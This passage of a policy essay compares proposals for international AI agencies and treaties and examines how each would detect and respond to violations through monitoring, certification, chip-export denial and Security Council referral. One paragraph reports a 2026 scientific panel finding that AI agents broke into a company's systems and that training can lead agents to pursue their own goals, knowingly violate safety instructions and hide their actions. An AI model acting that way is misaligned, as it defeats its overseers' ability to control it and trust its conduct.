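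The authors cite earlier calls, including OpenAI's statement, The Elders, Guterres, Chowdhury's article and the one by Marcus and Reuel, as discussions of the type of organisation they had in mind. They describe an agency's day-to-day work more systematically than any of these, but add little about what it would do with a violator.

### Four bodies, and what each could do about a violation

The Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Its main model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and Ho and colleagues suggest that it might share the IPCC's aim of being "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". The commission would have no compliance role because it would make no rules.

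The UN has since created a very similar body. In *A/RES/79/325* (2025), the General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel on AI and asked it for a yearly summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel has 40 members, including Bengio as a co-chair, and released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

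The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI then examined one of that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents, at the AI company Hugging Face. The immediate lesson, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they are doing. After something goes wrong, a scientific commission can do little more than examine the incident and report its findings, though its report might help a regulator build a case.

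The AI Safety Project would not deal with violations either. It would be modeled on the particle physics laboratory CERN and would give leading researchers the compute and model access they need for large-scale safety research.

The Frontier AI Collaborative has more potential for enforcement because it would have something to withhold, as the IAEA's founders expected their agency to have. This public-private partnership would acquire or develop advanced AI systems and distribute them to societies that the market serves badly. Ho and colleagues suggest offering membership to countries that join a governance regime, such as one that restricts military AI, and perhaps excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. They do not discuss cutting off a member that later breaks its promises. Cutting off access, like the take-downs that Bremmer and Suleyman proposed, would work only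 while the models stayed on the Collaborative's servers.

The standard-setting body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would "possibly" monitor compliance, so it is the only one of the four bodies whose own duties might include looking for violations.

### An enforcement heading without a penalty

Ho and colleagues present their scheme in a table of eight functions, divided into two groups. The first group covers research, scientific consensus, and the development and sharing of AI. The second has the heading "International Rulemaking and Enforcement", which is where a reader would expect to find penalties. It contains these four functions:

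| Function | What it involves | Possible use after a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Set safety norms and standards | Guidelines on how to develop, deploy and regulate AI | A rule to judge the conduct against |
| Support implementation of standards | Help in putting the guidelines into practice | Help for a state that lacked the capacity to comply |
| Monitor compliance | Audits and evaluations, certifications and licences | Evidence, and perhaps the loss of a certificate or licence |
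| Control AI inputs | Managing or monitoring models, compute, data and other ingredients | Perhaps a cut in supply |

The last column is an inference, because the paper defines the functions without explaining how anyone would use them against a violator. None of the functions is a penalty. Monitoring comes close, since a body that issues licences could presumably withdraw them, but the paper's definition mentions only issuing them.

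Controlling inputs also comes close to punishing violations. The paper cites, as an existing example, the American, Japanese and Dutch export controls that keep certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Those governments acted without an international body first finding China in breach of an AI standard, so the controls are a poor example of punishing a violation. The table also places this function under the Governance Organization, although the detailed description of that body covers only the other three functions.

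The review *International AI Institutions* lists the Governance Organization under both policy coordination and enforcement, but the enforcement entry describes only ways of monitoring, so the heading can easily mislead. One possible explanation for the heading is that regulators often use "enforcement" loosely, to include inspections.

The table also rates each function against four goals. Monitoring and input control each get a "maybe" for safe development and use. Both get a "yes" for managing geopolitical risks, but setting standards gets a "no". The authors therefore see the clearest need for monitoring where governments are tempted to undercut one another. They admit in a footnote that adequate monitoring would be "highly difficult" across major geopolitical divides, though they think the major powers might share an interest in safety.

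### From self-reporting to inspecting data centres

Ho and colleagues describe a range of monitoring methods, the least intrusive of which is self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. For AI, this could include registering large training runs. Self-reporting relies on violators to report themselves or on others to notice that they haven't.

A more intrusive approach is to examine governments. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization all check whether countries have adopted good regulations and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. An AI body that worked this way would mostly identify governments with weak laws, and would leave each government to catch violations by its own companies.

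In the more intrusive forms of monitoring, inspectors would detect and visit large data centres. The authors call this "partly analogous" to IAEA safeguards, but they attribute the idea to "some observers" and don't recommend it themselves. They warn that more intrusive monitoring may be harder to agree on.

They do not say anywhere in this range who would receive the evidence or decide whether it proved a violation. Under FATF, one of their models, the international body identifies offending countries and governments act against them. Finanssivalvonta's *International cooperation*, a page from Finland's financial supervisor, describes the "black list" that FATF reviewed in June 2026. FATF asks all its members to make extra checks on dealings with the listed countries and, in the most serious cases, such as North Korea, calls for countermeasures.

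Ho and colleagues note that many states adopt FATF standards, even without full membership, because they see doing so as in their own interests. Staying off the black list is presumably one of those interests, but the paper does not mention the list.

### Why an incentive to join is not a penalty

The paper discusses consequences under the heading "Incentivizing participation". States might restrict imports of AI from countries that the Governance Organization has not certified. Access to computing resources, or to AI technology from the Collaborative, might depend on taking part. The authors note that a small number of countries hold most of the cloud computing industry and the chip supply chain, so a few governments could make such conditions effective.

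The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, deals separately with incentives for states to join and penalties to deter members from cheating. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, requires members to ban trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that have not joined. A non-member can be exempt if the members determine that it is complying fully anyway.

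For members that exceed their limits, UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* begins with technical and financial help, then formal cautions, and ends with the suspension of rights under the treaty, including trade rights. In 2025, Israel reported that it had exceeded its 2024 limit for hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used in refrigeration. A country outside the treaty with the same consumption would have faced the trade ban from the start. In Israel's case, the committee noted that the country was working on a plan of action to return to compliance, according to UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*.

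The incentives Ho and colleagues propose resemble the ban on outsiders. Suppose one country refuses to join an AI agreement, while another joins, gets its certificate, buys advanced chips and secretly trains a forbidden model. Import restrictions would hurt the first country immediately. They would hurt the second only if someone withdrew its certificate, and even then it would keep the chips it had already bought. Ho and colleagues do not say who could withdraw a certificate, on what evidence, or whether the country could appeal.

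An incentive can become a penalty if access depends on continued good behaviour. "Participation" might be meant to include good behaviour, since a state that ignores the standards is hardly participating. But the organisation would still need a procedure for deciding that a member had stopped complying, and the paper does not describe one.

#### What the aviation comparison leaves out

Ho and colleagues compare import restrictions on AI to states closing their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without "ICAO-certification". The comparison is loose because ICAO describes applying its standards as a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of national authorities, so a government that turns away another country's aircraft on safety grounds is generally making its own decision.

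The aviation treaty does provide for penalties, and they would have served the authors better. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that under Article 88, member states may suspend the voting power of a member that fails to meet its responsibilities. Under Article 87, if the ICAO Council decides that an airline is not conforming to a final decision in a dispute, every member agrees to bar that airline from its airspace. An AI version would let a council rule that a developer had defied a final decision, which would oblige all members to block the developer's products.

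Several texts from 2025 fill in parts of the missing procedure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats access to peaceful nuclear technology as both a reason to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a benefit that violators can lose. For AI, it suggests comparable penalties, such as revoking compute licences and making chips deactivate themselves.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out a gradual response when the evidence is ambiguous. The verifier could first request clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of computing clusters, and finally impose partial penalties. This would suit AI better than a single severe sanction, because inspectors will often have suspicions long before they have proof.

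The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also gives an Executive Council the power to decide that a member has violated the agreement. The council could then require the member to accept more monitoring or give up AI hardware, which would deal with chips it had already bought. The drafters chose a five-day deadline for answering a request for clarification, half the maximum the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, because AI develops so quickly.

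### The fear of secret violations

Ho and colleagues address cheating most directly when discussing "high stakes agreements" on AI development by states, such as arms control treaties, which they consider a more distant prospect. They write that some states may be especially reluctant to join because they fear "clandestine noncompliance" by others. Governments may also worry that inspectors will expose state secrets to their adversaries.

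Their remedies all concern detection. Advanced AI currently needs a lot of compute, which makes large projects easier to track, and automated monitoring might examine training runs without revealing secrets. They expect such measures to depend more on negotiated inspections than on states' own intelligence gathering, and they do not expect the negotiations to be easy. They call the talks over verifying the Chemical Weapons Convention fraught and note that similar talks for the Biological Weapons Convention failed.

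Detection would calm some of these fears, because a state that can see a rival cheating can at least stop complying itself. But a government considering giving up a military advantage will also want to know what happens to a state that cheats. Strict penalties might discourage states that expect to break the rules, but make the agreement more attractive to those that intend to follow them. The authors discuss only states' reluctance, not whether a credible response to violations could reduce it.

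OpenAI's statement had mentioned that costs were falling. Ho and colleagues, citing other researchers, estimate that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in four years. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. They argue that there is still no structured way to judge whether proposed AI agreements are enforceable.

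*International Institutions for Advanced AI* never mentions the Security Council, even in its references. It cites the IAEA for its safeguards and nuclear fuel bank, but does not mention the Agency's duty to report violators to the Council.

### The authors' reasons for caution

Ho and colleagues think a Governance Organization "may be valuable" if advanced AI poses global risks that countries cannot defend against on their own with technical measures. But international standard-setting is usually slow, and frontier AI changes so fast that a frontier model may be outdated and widely available a year later. Deciding which systems to control is also hard when billions of people already use AI.

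Membership is another difficulty. The paper says it may be important for the rules to cover every country, particularly those with leading AI companies. A smaller club of like-minded countries could decide more quickly but might find it harder to bring in the others later. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a post announcing the paper, Ho (2023) asked how countries could be persuaded to accept monitoring at all. Someone who doubts that states will admit inspectors has an understandable reason to put off the question of sanctions.

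A study can also reasonably leave out penalties to limit its scope. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers only verification and explicitly separates it from the enforcement that would follow a violation. Ho and colleagues list several matters that they leave out or regard as uncertain, such as whether to create new institutions or adapt old ones, but they do not list the response to a violation. They say their taxonomy of eight functions is not exhaustive, so they could have added "respond to violations" as a ninth without changing the others.

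In a summary of *International Institutions for Advanced AI* published that August, Ho (2023) called for more work on how to design such bodies in practice and whether their problems could be solved. The same month, Trager and co-authors published a plan that expanded the import restriction into a full system of certification and trade.

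## Leaving enforcement to states through trade and chip supply

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) covered noncompliance more fully than any of the 2023 texts discussed so far. It proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify governments as meeting common safety standards. Other governments would shut uncertified countries out of the AI trade. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and three (Trager, Lewis Ho and Allison Carnegie) had worked on the July paper.

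### From a firm's breach to a trade ban

The IAIO would set standards for national licensing systems. The paper sketches one that would require licences for frontier models trained with more than a set amount of compute, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not sell computing power to an unlicensed company or project.

Suppose a company trains a model above the threshold and skips the required safety evaluation. Its home regulator can penalise it or refuse it a new licence, since licensing depends partly on a company's record of compliance. Without a licence, the company can no longer rent the computing power it needs. If the regulator takes either step, the country keeps its certificate and the case goes no further. Unlike the nuclear agreements, the plan would not treat a private firm's breach as the government's own.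 A government fails only if its rules are too lax or it doesn't enforce them.

Countries that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, but they would still have to impose the penalties themselves.

The IAIO would check whether a country has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them. According to the paper, these checks would probably resemble FATF's reviews of countries' defences against money laundering, which assess 11 practical outcomes. A country whose regulator ignored a breach ought to fail such a review.

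The IAIO might not notice a violation, however. In countries with frontier developers, only the national agency would inspect companies, acting as a "firewall" to keep their technical secrets from the IAIO. The IAIO would therefore depend heavily on information from the government it was judging. The paper cites a remark by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, that an elevator inspection is less credible if the building's owner carries it out. The paper uses the remark to explain why a state might invite IAIO monitoring, but it is also a good argument against letting the United States and China inspect their own companies. As a partial remedy, the IAIO could track the location and ownership of AI chips, which would give it some evidence of its own.

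If the IAIO finds that a country falls short, it withholds certification, which is the plan's equivalent of a finding by the IAEA Board. The paper discusses who might sit on the IAIO's board but doesn't specify what majority would decide, how much warning a country would get or whether it could appeal.

Under the proposal, the penalty is the loss of "conditional market access". Certified states would admit only AI products whose supply chains run entirely through certified countries. The rule would also cover any AI used in developing a product, so a carmaker that designed its engines with uncertified software could lose export markets. Certified states could also refuse to sell chips, models and other inputs to an uncertified country. The proposal suggests copying the "no undercut" policy that existing export-control groups use to stop buyers from shopping around for a more willing seller.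 A certificate would not guarantee a supply of chips, because governments would keep their other export restrictions.

Aviation and shipping already work similarly. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country does not. The International Maritime Organization has no enforcement powers, but ports act on its audits by detaining or turning away ships from countries that fall short.

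A trade ban would hurt every AI exporter in the country, including those that had followed the rules. This would be unfair to them, but it would give them a strong reason to press their government to deal with the offender.

### Making the trade ban compulsory

In the basic version of the plan, each state decides for itself whether to adopt the trade restrictions. This invites free-riding, because a state that bans a violator's products loses trade and risks retaliation, while all the others share the benefit of deterrence.

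In the stronger version, after some time to prepare, a state must write the restrictions into its own law to be certified. If it went on buying from a violator, it would lose its certificate and its access to the other members' markets. Enforcement would become the default, and states that wanted to spare a violator would have to use political capital to change the international rules. The paper says this turns the usual logic "on its head to some extent", because states would need collective action to avoid enforcement.

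Suppose, for illustration, that a country does $50 billion a year of AI trade with certified states, $30 billion of it with one very large market. It also does $2 billion with a violator. Banning trade with the violator would cost the country $2 billion and protect the $50 billion, so it has a selfish reason to comply. If the large market then leaves the agreement, the country can stay certified only by banning trade with that market too. It would lose $32 billion in trade to protect $20 billion, so it would do better to leave as well. Its departure would make certification less valuable to the states that stayed.

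The paper acknowledges that the exit of a key state could start a cascade that reduced the agreement to its weaker version, "if it survived at all", and that a few markets might be large enough to set it off. It also says the stronger version would probably need more political will at the start. In favour of the stronger version, it cites maritime regulation, where it says a similar requirement has worked well, and research suggesting that treaties with trade measures are more likely to achieve their aims.

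Enforcement would also be less automatic than the word "default" suggests. The IAIO would have to notice when a member had passed a ban but was not applying it, and its board would have to be willing to decertify that member as well as the original violator. Punishing a violator and several of its trading partners is much harder than punishing the violator alone.

### The authors' case against the Security Council

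Trager and colleagues consider an agency modeled on the IAEA that would inspect all AI activities and refer violations to the Security Council. They attribute this design to OpenAI and to Ho and colleagues, although neither mentions the Council. They call the referral process "highly politicized" and argue that AI's rapid development requires faster responses. The IAEA Board took 15 months to send its finding on Iran to the Council, which supports their point about speed.

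They also think the permanent members have less in common over AI than over nuclear weapons. All five want to keep other countries from getting the bomb, which makes the IAEA easier to govern. On AI, their interests in regulation diverge somewhat, and some might use monitoring to learn what a rival's leading companies can do. The paper concedes in a footnote that the five do share some interests, such as preventing global catastrophes and stopping smaller actors from threatening them with open-source models.

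Another objection is to the inspections themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, so it offers little precedent for inspecting the countries that lead in a technology. Inspectors would also probably need deep access to a frontier company's methods, and the paper raises the concern that this knowledge would spread.

These are good reasons to avoid relying on the Council, but they don't all favour the IAIO. The permanent members would bring their divergent interests to the IAIO's board too, which is why the paper calls the IAIO's governance a "difficult issue". It suggests reserving seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, which could give a likely violator a say in its own certification.

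The IAIO's speed advantage also depends on who is at fault. A national regulator could act against a company within days, but if the regulator itself was at fault, the formal response would have to wait for an audit and a board decision. Individual governments could act sooner. In 2015, after a charter flight from Sharm el Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert, the United Kingdom on its own stopped all flights to and from the airport. A government worried about a foreign AI system could suspend imports in the same way.

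The paper's table of possible models lists the IAIO as having enforcement and the IAEA as having only partial enforcement, because the IAEA just refers violations to the UN Security Council. This slightly overstates the IAIO's role, since it would also leave penalties to governments. The nuclear system also has some enforcement by states, through its rule for suppliers.

### Military AI, software and the largest markets

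The plan leaves out AI built "under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as military and intelligence work. Trager and his coauthors expected arms control to be slow, and private companies led the field: in 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, against an estimated $3 billion from the US government. They hoped civilian rules would be a testing ground for military ones. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack write that they expect military and intelligence systems to need a distinct approach.

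If a company trained a forbidden model, its government could use this exclusion by taking over the project for the armed forces. The IAIO's standards would then no longer apply to the project, and the country could keep both its certificate and its supply of chips.

National laws have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes recurring exemptions for defence and national security across the jurisdictions studied, with the clearest in the EU's AI Act. Governments often don't publish the rules that apply instead, so an outsider can't tell whether those rules are secret or don't exist. An IAIO auditor would have the same difficulty with an exempt project.

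Trager later addressed technologies with military uses directly. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) concluded that governance below the level of the state is insufficient when the rewards for harmful conduct outweigh the social disapproval it attracts.

Software is a problem even within the civilian sector. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy and send abroad. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so many more people could use a smuggled model than could build one. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods and predicts that export controls will have to evolve.

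An import ban would work best against a company that sells openly to customers in certified countries. It would do much less about a free model that people download, or a product whose designers secretly used an uncertified model. The paper mentions forestry, where certifiers follow wood through every stage of the supply chain because buyers can't tell certified timber from the rest. It suggests that digital marks could help trace software in a similar way, but a developer facing a ban would have a strong reason to hide where its model came from.

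Such leaks could also weaken the ban's legal basis. The paper argues that World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions to protect life, health and national security. Trade judges might still apply a "necessity test", which weighs the importance of the aim, how much the ban contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The paper concludes that the restrictions would probably pass if they reduced risk effectively, so a ban that stopped the products but let the model through would be harder to defend.

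The size of the largest markets is the most serious limit. American aviation inspectors have influence because so many airlines want to fly to the United States, but no other country has comparable influence over the United States. If the IAIO decertified the United States, the remaining members would have to give up American AI and every product that depended on it. China would be somewhat easier to exclude from the chip trade, since the United States and its allies already restrict what it can buy, but its market is also very large. These two countries have the leading developers, so the most important violation would probably come from one of them, and it could start the cascade that the paper describes.

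### Belfield's inspecting agency and chip agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed using the supply of advanced chips as leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025, combines an International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would set safeguards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not meet the agency's safeguards. Belfield took this idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule for nuclear suppliers.

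The table compares the two plans using the five questions from the nuclear case.

| Question | Trager and colleagues' IAIO | Belfield's agency and chip agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty, a firm or a state? | The state, which must license and police its firms | Firms under national rules; states, if they want to import chips |
| Who decides that a breach occurred? | The IAIO, by withholding certification | Not settled; the agency would help to monitor compliance |
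| Who learns of it? | At least the certified states, which have to apply the bans | At least the chip-exporting members |
| What follows? | Loss of markets for AI products, and of chips and other inputs | Loss of access to the most advanced chips |
| Who carries that out, and can anyone block it? | Certified states, under their own laws; a key market could undermine the bans by leaving | Chip-exporting states; a major supplier could undermine the ban by continuing to sell |

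Belfield says the IAIO would monitor governments and the new agency would monitor firms and their computing clusters, but calls this a difference of degree. The agency would also judge governments, because only states with a certified system of regulation could import advanced chips.

Inspectors would begin by comparing companies' publications with their commitments, then try out remote monitoring that does not reveal what a chip is computing. Eventually they might visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. Belfield notes that the IAEA took 13 years to agree on its inspection model.

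#### How chip denial would affect a violator

Suppose a country passes inspection, buys a large number of advanced chips and then lets one of its companies train a forbidden model. Suppliers would stop selling the country new chips. It would fall behind as its chips became outdated, because companies need each new generation to compete at the frontier. If it returned to compliance, the members could reconsider the cutoff. The penalty would be serious over several years but would come too late to stop a training run already under way.

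Members could respond more quickly through the chips themselves. Belfield describes a "remote enforcement" feature that would make a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received approval from an outside party. He proposes this mainly as a defence against smuggling, but members could presumably use it against a violator. It would work even on chips the violator already had. The feature would need years of development, and buyers would have to accept that foreigners could switch off their computers.

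Chip denial is attractive mainly because it needs very few participants. Belfield estimates that only about one in 400,000 chips is among the most advanced, and places the crucial suppliers in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects these countries to cooperate out of self-interest, because a country that regulates its own developers would not want to equip a "compute haven" where other companies could avoid such rules, just as governments dislike tax havens.

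Suppliers have other interests, and they have not cooperated fully. According to War on the Rocks, Japan and the Netherlands never matched every part of the American controls on China, such as the ban on citizens working in advanced Chinese chip factories. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that too much control by Washington would cut American companies off from major foreign markets. It recommended ranking countries in tiers for access to chips and using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". Such bargaining could undermine a safety agreement, because a government might accept other concessions in return for selling chips to a country that had failed its inspection.

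A country could also join, build up its industry and then leave. A draft treaty published on the website If Anyone Builds It would allow members to sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders, much as Belfield proposes. Its drafters suggest stricter rules for chipmaking equipment, because chips usually last only a few years, but a country that left with its own factories could keep making them.

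#### What the chip agreement depends on

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and efforts to train models with less compute. It might also cause the same resentment as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal treatment of nuclear and non-nuclear states. Belfield gives the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as examples of large chip buyers that might object.

The plan assumes that frontier AI will continue to need enormous compute, and Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker otherwise. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that experts regularly revise compute thresholds as training becomes more efficient, using tests of what models can do with less compute. But each time the thresholds fall, more chips and buyers would probably come under control, and the agreement would lose the narrow scope that makes it practical.

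Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that comparing AI governance to nuclear non-proliferation inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Belfield answers critics who call AI intangible by arguing that training a frontier model takes a huge amount of physical equipment and energy, which inspectors can monitor. This is a good answer while a model is in training, but it doesn't help much once copies of the finished model are circulating.

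Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, partly because of fears about espionage. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) also calls for the United States and its democratic allies to lead. Belfield argues that the chip agreement would still treat China better than existing export controls do, because China could regain access to chips by giving verifiable assurances. But China would have to satisfy an agency it would probably not belong to, and admit inspectors who answered to its rivals.

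The plan also does not explain how the other suppliers would deal with a violation by the United States. In discussing a possible joint AI project, Belfield considers whether American allies could withhold chips, talent and energy from the United States, and thinks this possibility might give them some leverage. But the East Asian suppliers rely on American protection against China, and Belfield doubts that they could replace it.

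## Proposals that gave an international body the response, and whether they named the Security Council

Trager and colleagues argued against referring violations to the Security Council. Two earlier proposals gave the Council a possible role. Several texts from 2023 also gave an international body some part in responding to violations, such as issuing warnings, ordering companies to stop, or running the only laboratory allowed to build the most advanced models.

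### How common enforcement bodies were

In *International AI Institutions*, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sorted 49 proposals into seven models and called those for enforcing standards or restrictions "particularly widespread and prevalent". They discuss about fifteen agencies, treaties and registries under that model, and four arrangements meant mainly to build confidence between states.

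These numbers overstate how many authors had planned for violations. Maas and Villalobos define the model by its purpose of preventing people from making, spreading or irresponsibly using a dangerous technology. The tools they list are bans, non-proliferation regimes, export-control lists, monitoring, licensing, and registers of key materials. A government could use export controls or the loss of a licence as a penalty, but the list includes no procedure for deciding whether someone has broken a rule. A proposal can therefore count as enforcement without a noncompliance provision, as OpenAI's 2023 statement does.

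Some other proposals went much further. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted a "global watchdog agency" with legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks). Turchin and co-authors proposed a UN-backed control agency and accepted that it would amount to a world government for containing AI. In 2023, Chowdhury proposed a global body, and Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a stability board, both with direct power over companies or their models.

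Other proposals divided responsibility between an international body and governments. In 2013, Wilson proposed a treaty under which a group of experts would decide whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" about a line of research. If so, states would have to regulate it or temporarily prohibit it. Nemitz proposed a treaty modeled on the law of the sea, with an international court to enforce it.

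Gutierrez's plan has the most complete procedure in the review. A forum of member states would decide by supermajority, and a secretariat could issue "red notices" about dangerous AI systems, modelled on Interpol's. An arbitration board would hear complaints from member states and from developers who wanted to contest a notice. This gives a company more protection than the nuclear system gives a state, which cannot take the IAEA Board's finding to arbitration. But a red notice is a warning, and governments would presumably decide for themselves how to respond, as they do with Interpol's.

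Only one proposal in Maas and Villalobos's discussion of enforcement relies on the Security Council. Nindler suggested an International Enforcement Agency to support a treaty on safe AI research. Its mission, to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution" of AI to peace, health and prosperity, copies the IAEA Statute almost word for word. In extreme cases, force authorised under Chapter VII of the UN Charter could back up the agency's work. Maas and Villalobos place the proposal among the relatively early ones, so it did not come out of the 2023 campaign.

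### Chesterman's agency and its red lines

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, also proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA. His International Artificial Intelligence Agency would uphold a few global "red lines", the main one being a ban on weaponising AI. Read narrowly, the ban covers lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. Chesterman also proposed a broader reading that would cover any AI system with a real risk of becoming uncontrollable or uncontainable.

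Another red line would require states to prevent the deployment of any system that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. Chesterman compared this to the transponders that identify aircraft in flight. He thought a public register of every AI system would be unworkable because it might have to include every computer program. He suggested instead that systems identify themselves or carry a digital signature.

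#### What would follow a violation

Chesterman wanted the agency to take "a graduated approach to enforcement", which suggests increasingly severe steps, but he did not list any. To help identify violators, the agency would gather and share information about "rogue" systems. It would also need forensic experts to trace whoever was responsible, a task he considered difficult and perhaps impossible.

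He was also vague about who would decide that a state had crossed a red line. He credited the IAEA's effectiveness partly to its Board of Governors, which meets five times a year. He offered this as a lesson for the AI agency, so he probably expected it to have a similar board. He wrote that the agency would have "teeth" only if it rested on the public authority of states.

In the same passage, Chesterman wrote, "An AI emergency could rise to the level that it justifies Security Council action."

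Chesterman's plan differs from the IAEA's reporting rule because its trigger is an emergency. If a government secretly deployed an autonomous weapon that crossed the red line but caused no crisis, a finding against it would go to the Council under the IAEA's rule but might never get there under Chesterman's plan. An accident with an AI system, however, could come before the Council under his plan even if nobody had broken a rule.

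Chesterman described the Security Council drawing on the agency's experts, as it drew on the IAEA's in dealing with North Korea, Iraq and Iran. But he did not give the agency a duty to report violations to the Council either.

#### When a state answers for a company

Chesterman's legal analysis explains why an AI treaty would need to say who is responsible. International law generally holds a state responsible for bodies that exercise governmental authority, and he argued that these bodies include AI systems used by government agencies and their subcontractors, even if a system goes beyond its instructions. It does not generally hold a state responsible for what a private company does.

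A state's main duty regarding private activity is "due diligence", meaning reasonable efforts to prevent harm to other countries. It must also warn them if harm occurs. If a company's model escaped and damaged computers abroad, a government that had supervised the company properly might not have broken any international rule.

A treaty could be stricter. Chesterman's example is the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes a state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground from objects launched from its territory. Under an AI treaty written this way, investigators would not have to determine whether a government had supervised a company carefully enough. They would still have to establish which country the system came from, and the traceability rule would help them do that.

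#### Why Chesterman wanted a limited agency

Chesterman considered the weakness of international law "a feature, not a bug", because fewer states would adhere to stricter laws or join stronger institutions. He also accepted that powerful states might want special treatment. After smallpox was eradicated, the United States and Russia kept the only known stocks of the virus, partly because of Cold War politics. A similar bargain on AI might help bring in the leading powers, but it would exempt the states most able to cross the red lines.

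Chesterman did not expect governments to report their own emergencies readily, especially if a state thought nobody would identify it as the source of an uncontrollable system. The Soviet Union was slow to disclose the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and states adopted a treaty later that year requiring them to report such accidents. He thought states would probably accept a similar duty for AI soon after the first real emergency, if not before.

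He doubted that they would agree to more because states had negotiated the Council's powers during the Second World War, and by 2021 AI had caused nothing as frightening.

In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman describes the trouble states have had giving the UN its own forces. Some internationalists wanted a global air force that could act quickly against an aggressor. Under the compromise in Article 43 of the Charter, states would make national forces available to the Security Council through special agreements, to be negotiated "as soon as possible". Eighty years later, they had not concluded any. Nindler's plan to back an AI agency with force would therefore depend on governments volunteering troops or aircraft for each case.

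The same essay points out that the UN often has trouble dealing directly with companies. The General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, a non-binding one from March 2024, called on states to avoid systems that pose undue risks to human rights, but only encouraged companies to obey applicable law. A developer that broke the rules would probably be a company, so an agency inside the UN system would still need a government to act against it.

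### Treaties built around a compute limit

Other proposals would directly restrict the training of powerful models. They set limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews many of these proposals, and the table shows three of them.

| Proposal | International body | Limit on training |
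|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence | An organisation for "monitoring, enforcement, and research", and an international laboratory | Regulation above 10²¹ FLOP; only the laboratory may exceed 10²⁴ |
| Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | A commission and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory | Only the laboratory may exceed 10²³ FLOP; nobody may exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
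| PauseAI's proposed treaty | An International AI Safety Agency | Regulation above 10²⁵ FLOP, with further tests based on a model's size and expected capabilities |

If a company trained a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, it would violate Bilge's treaty, which allows only the joint laboratory to train a model that large. Miotti and Wasil's proposal would regulate the model, so the company would have to show that it met the requirements. PauseAI's compute limit would not apply, since it is 20 times the amount the company used.

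A numerical limit makes a breach easier to establish, because an inspector who can measure the compute used in training does not have to decide whether the finished model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil wanted the treaty's members to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, so a conference of governments would control it even if the organisation enforced it.

#### An international laboratory with a monopoly

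The laboratory in Miotti and Wasil's plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in a separate 2023 paper. According to *International AI Institutions*, Miotti wanted it to be the world's only advanced AI research facility, with a global moratorium on other systems above a set amount of compute. MAGIC would share its breakthroughs only after showing they were safe.

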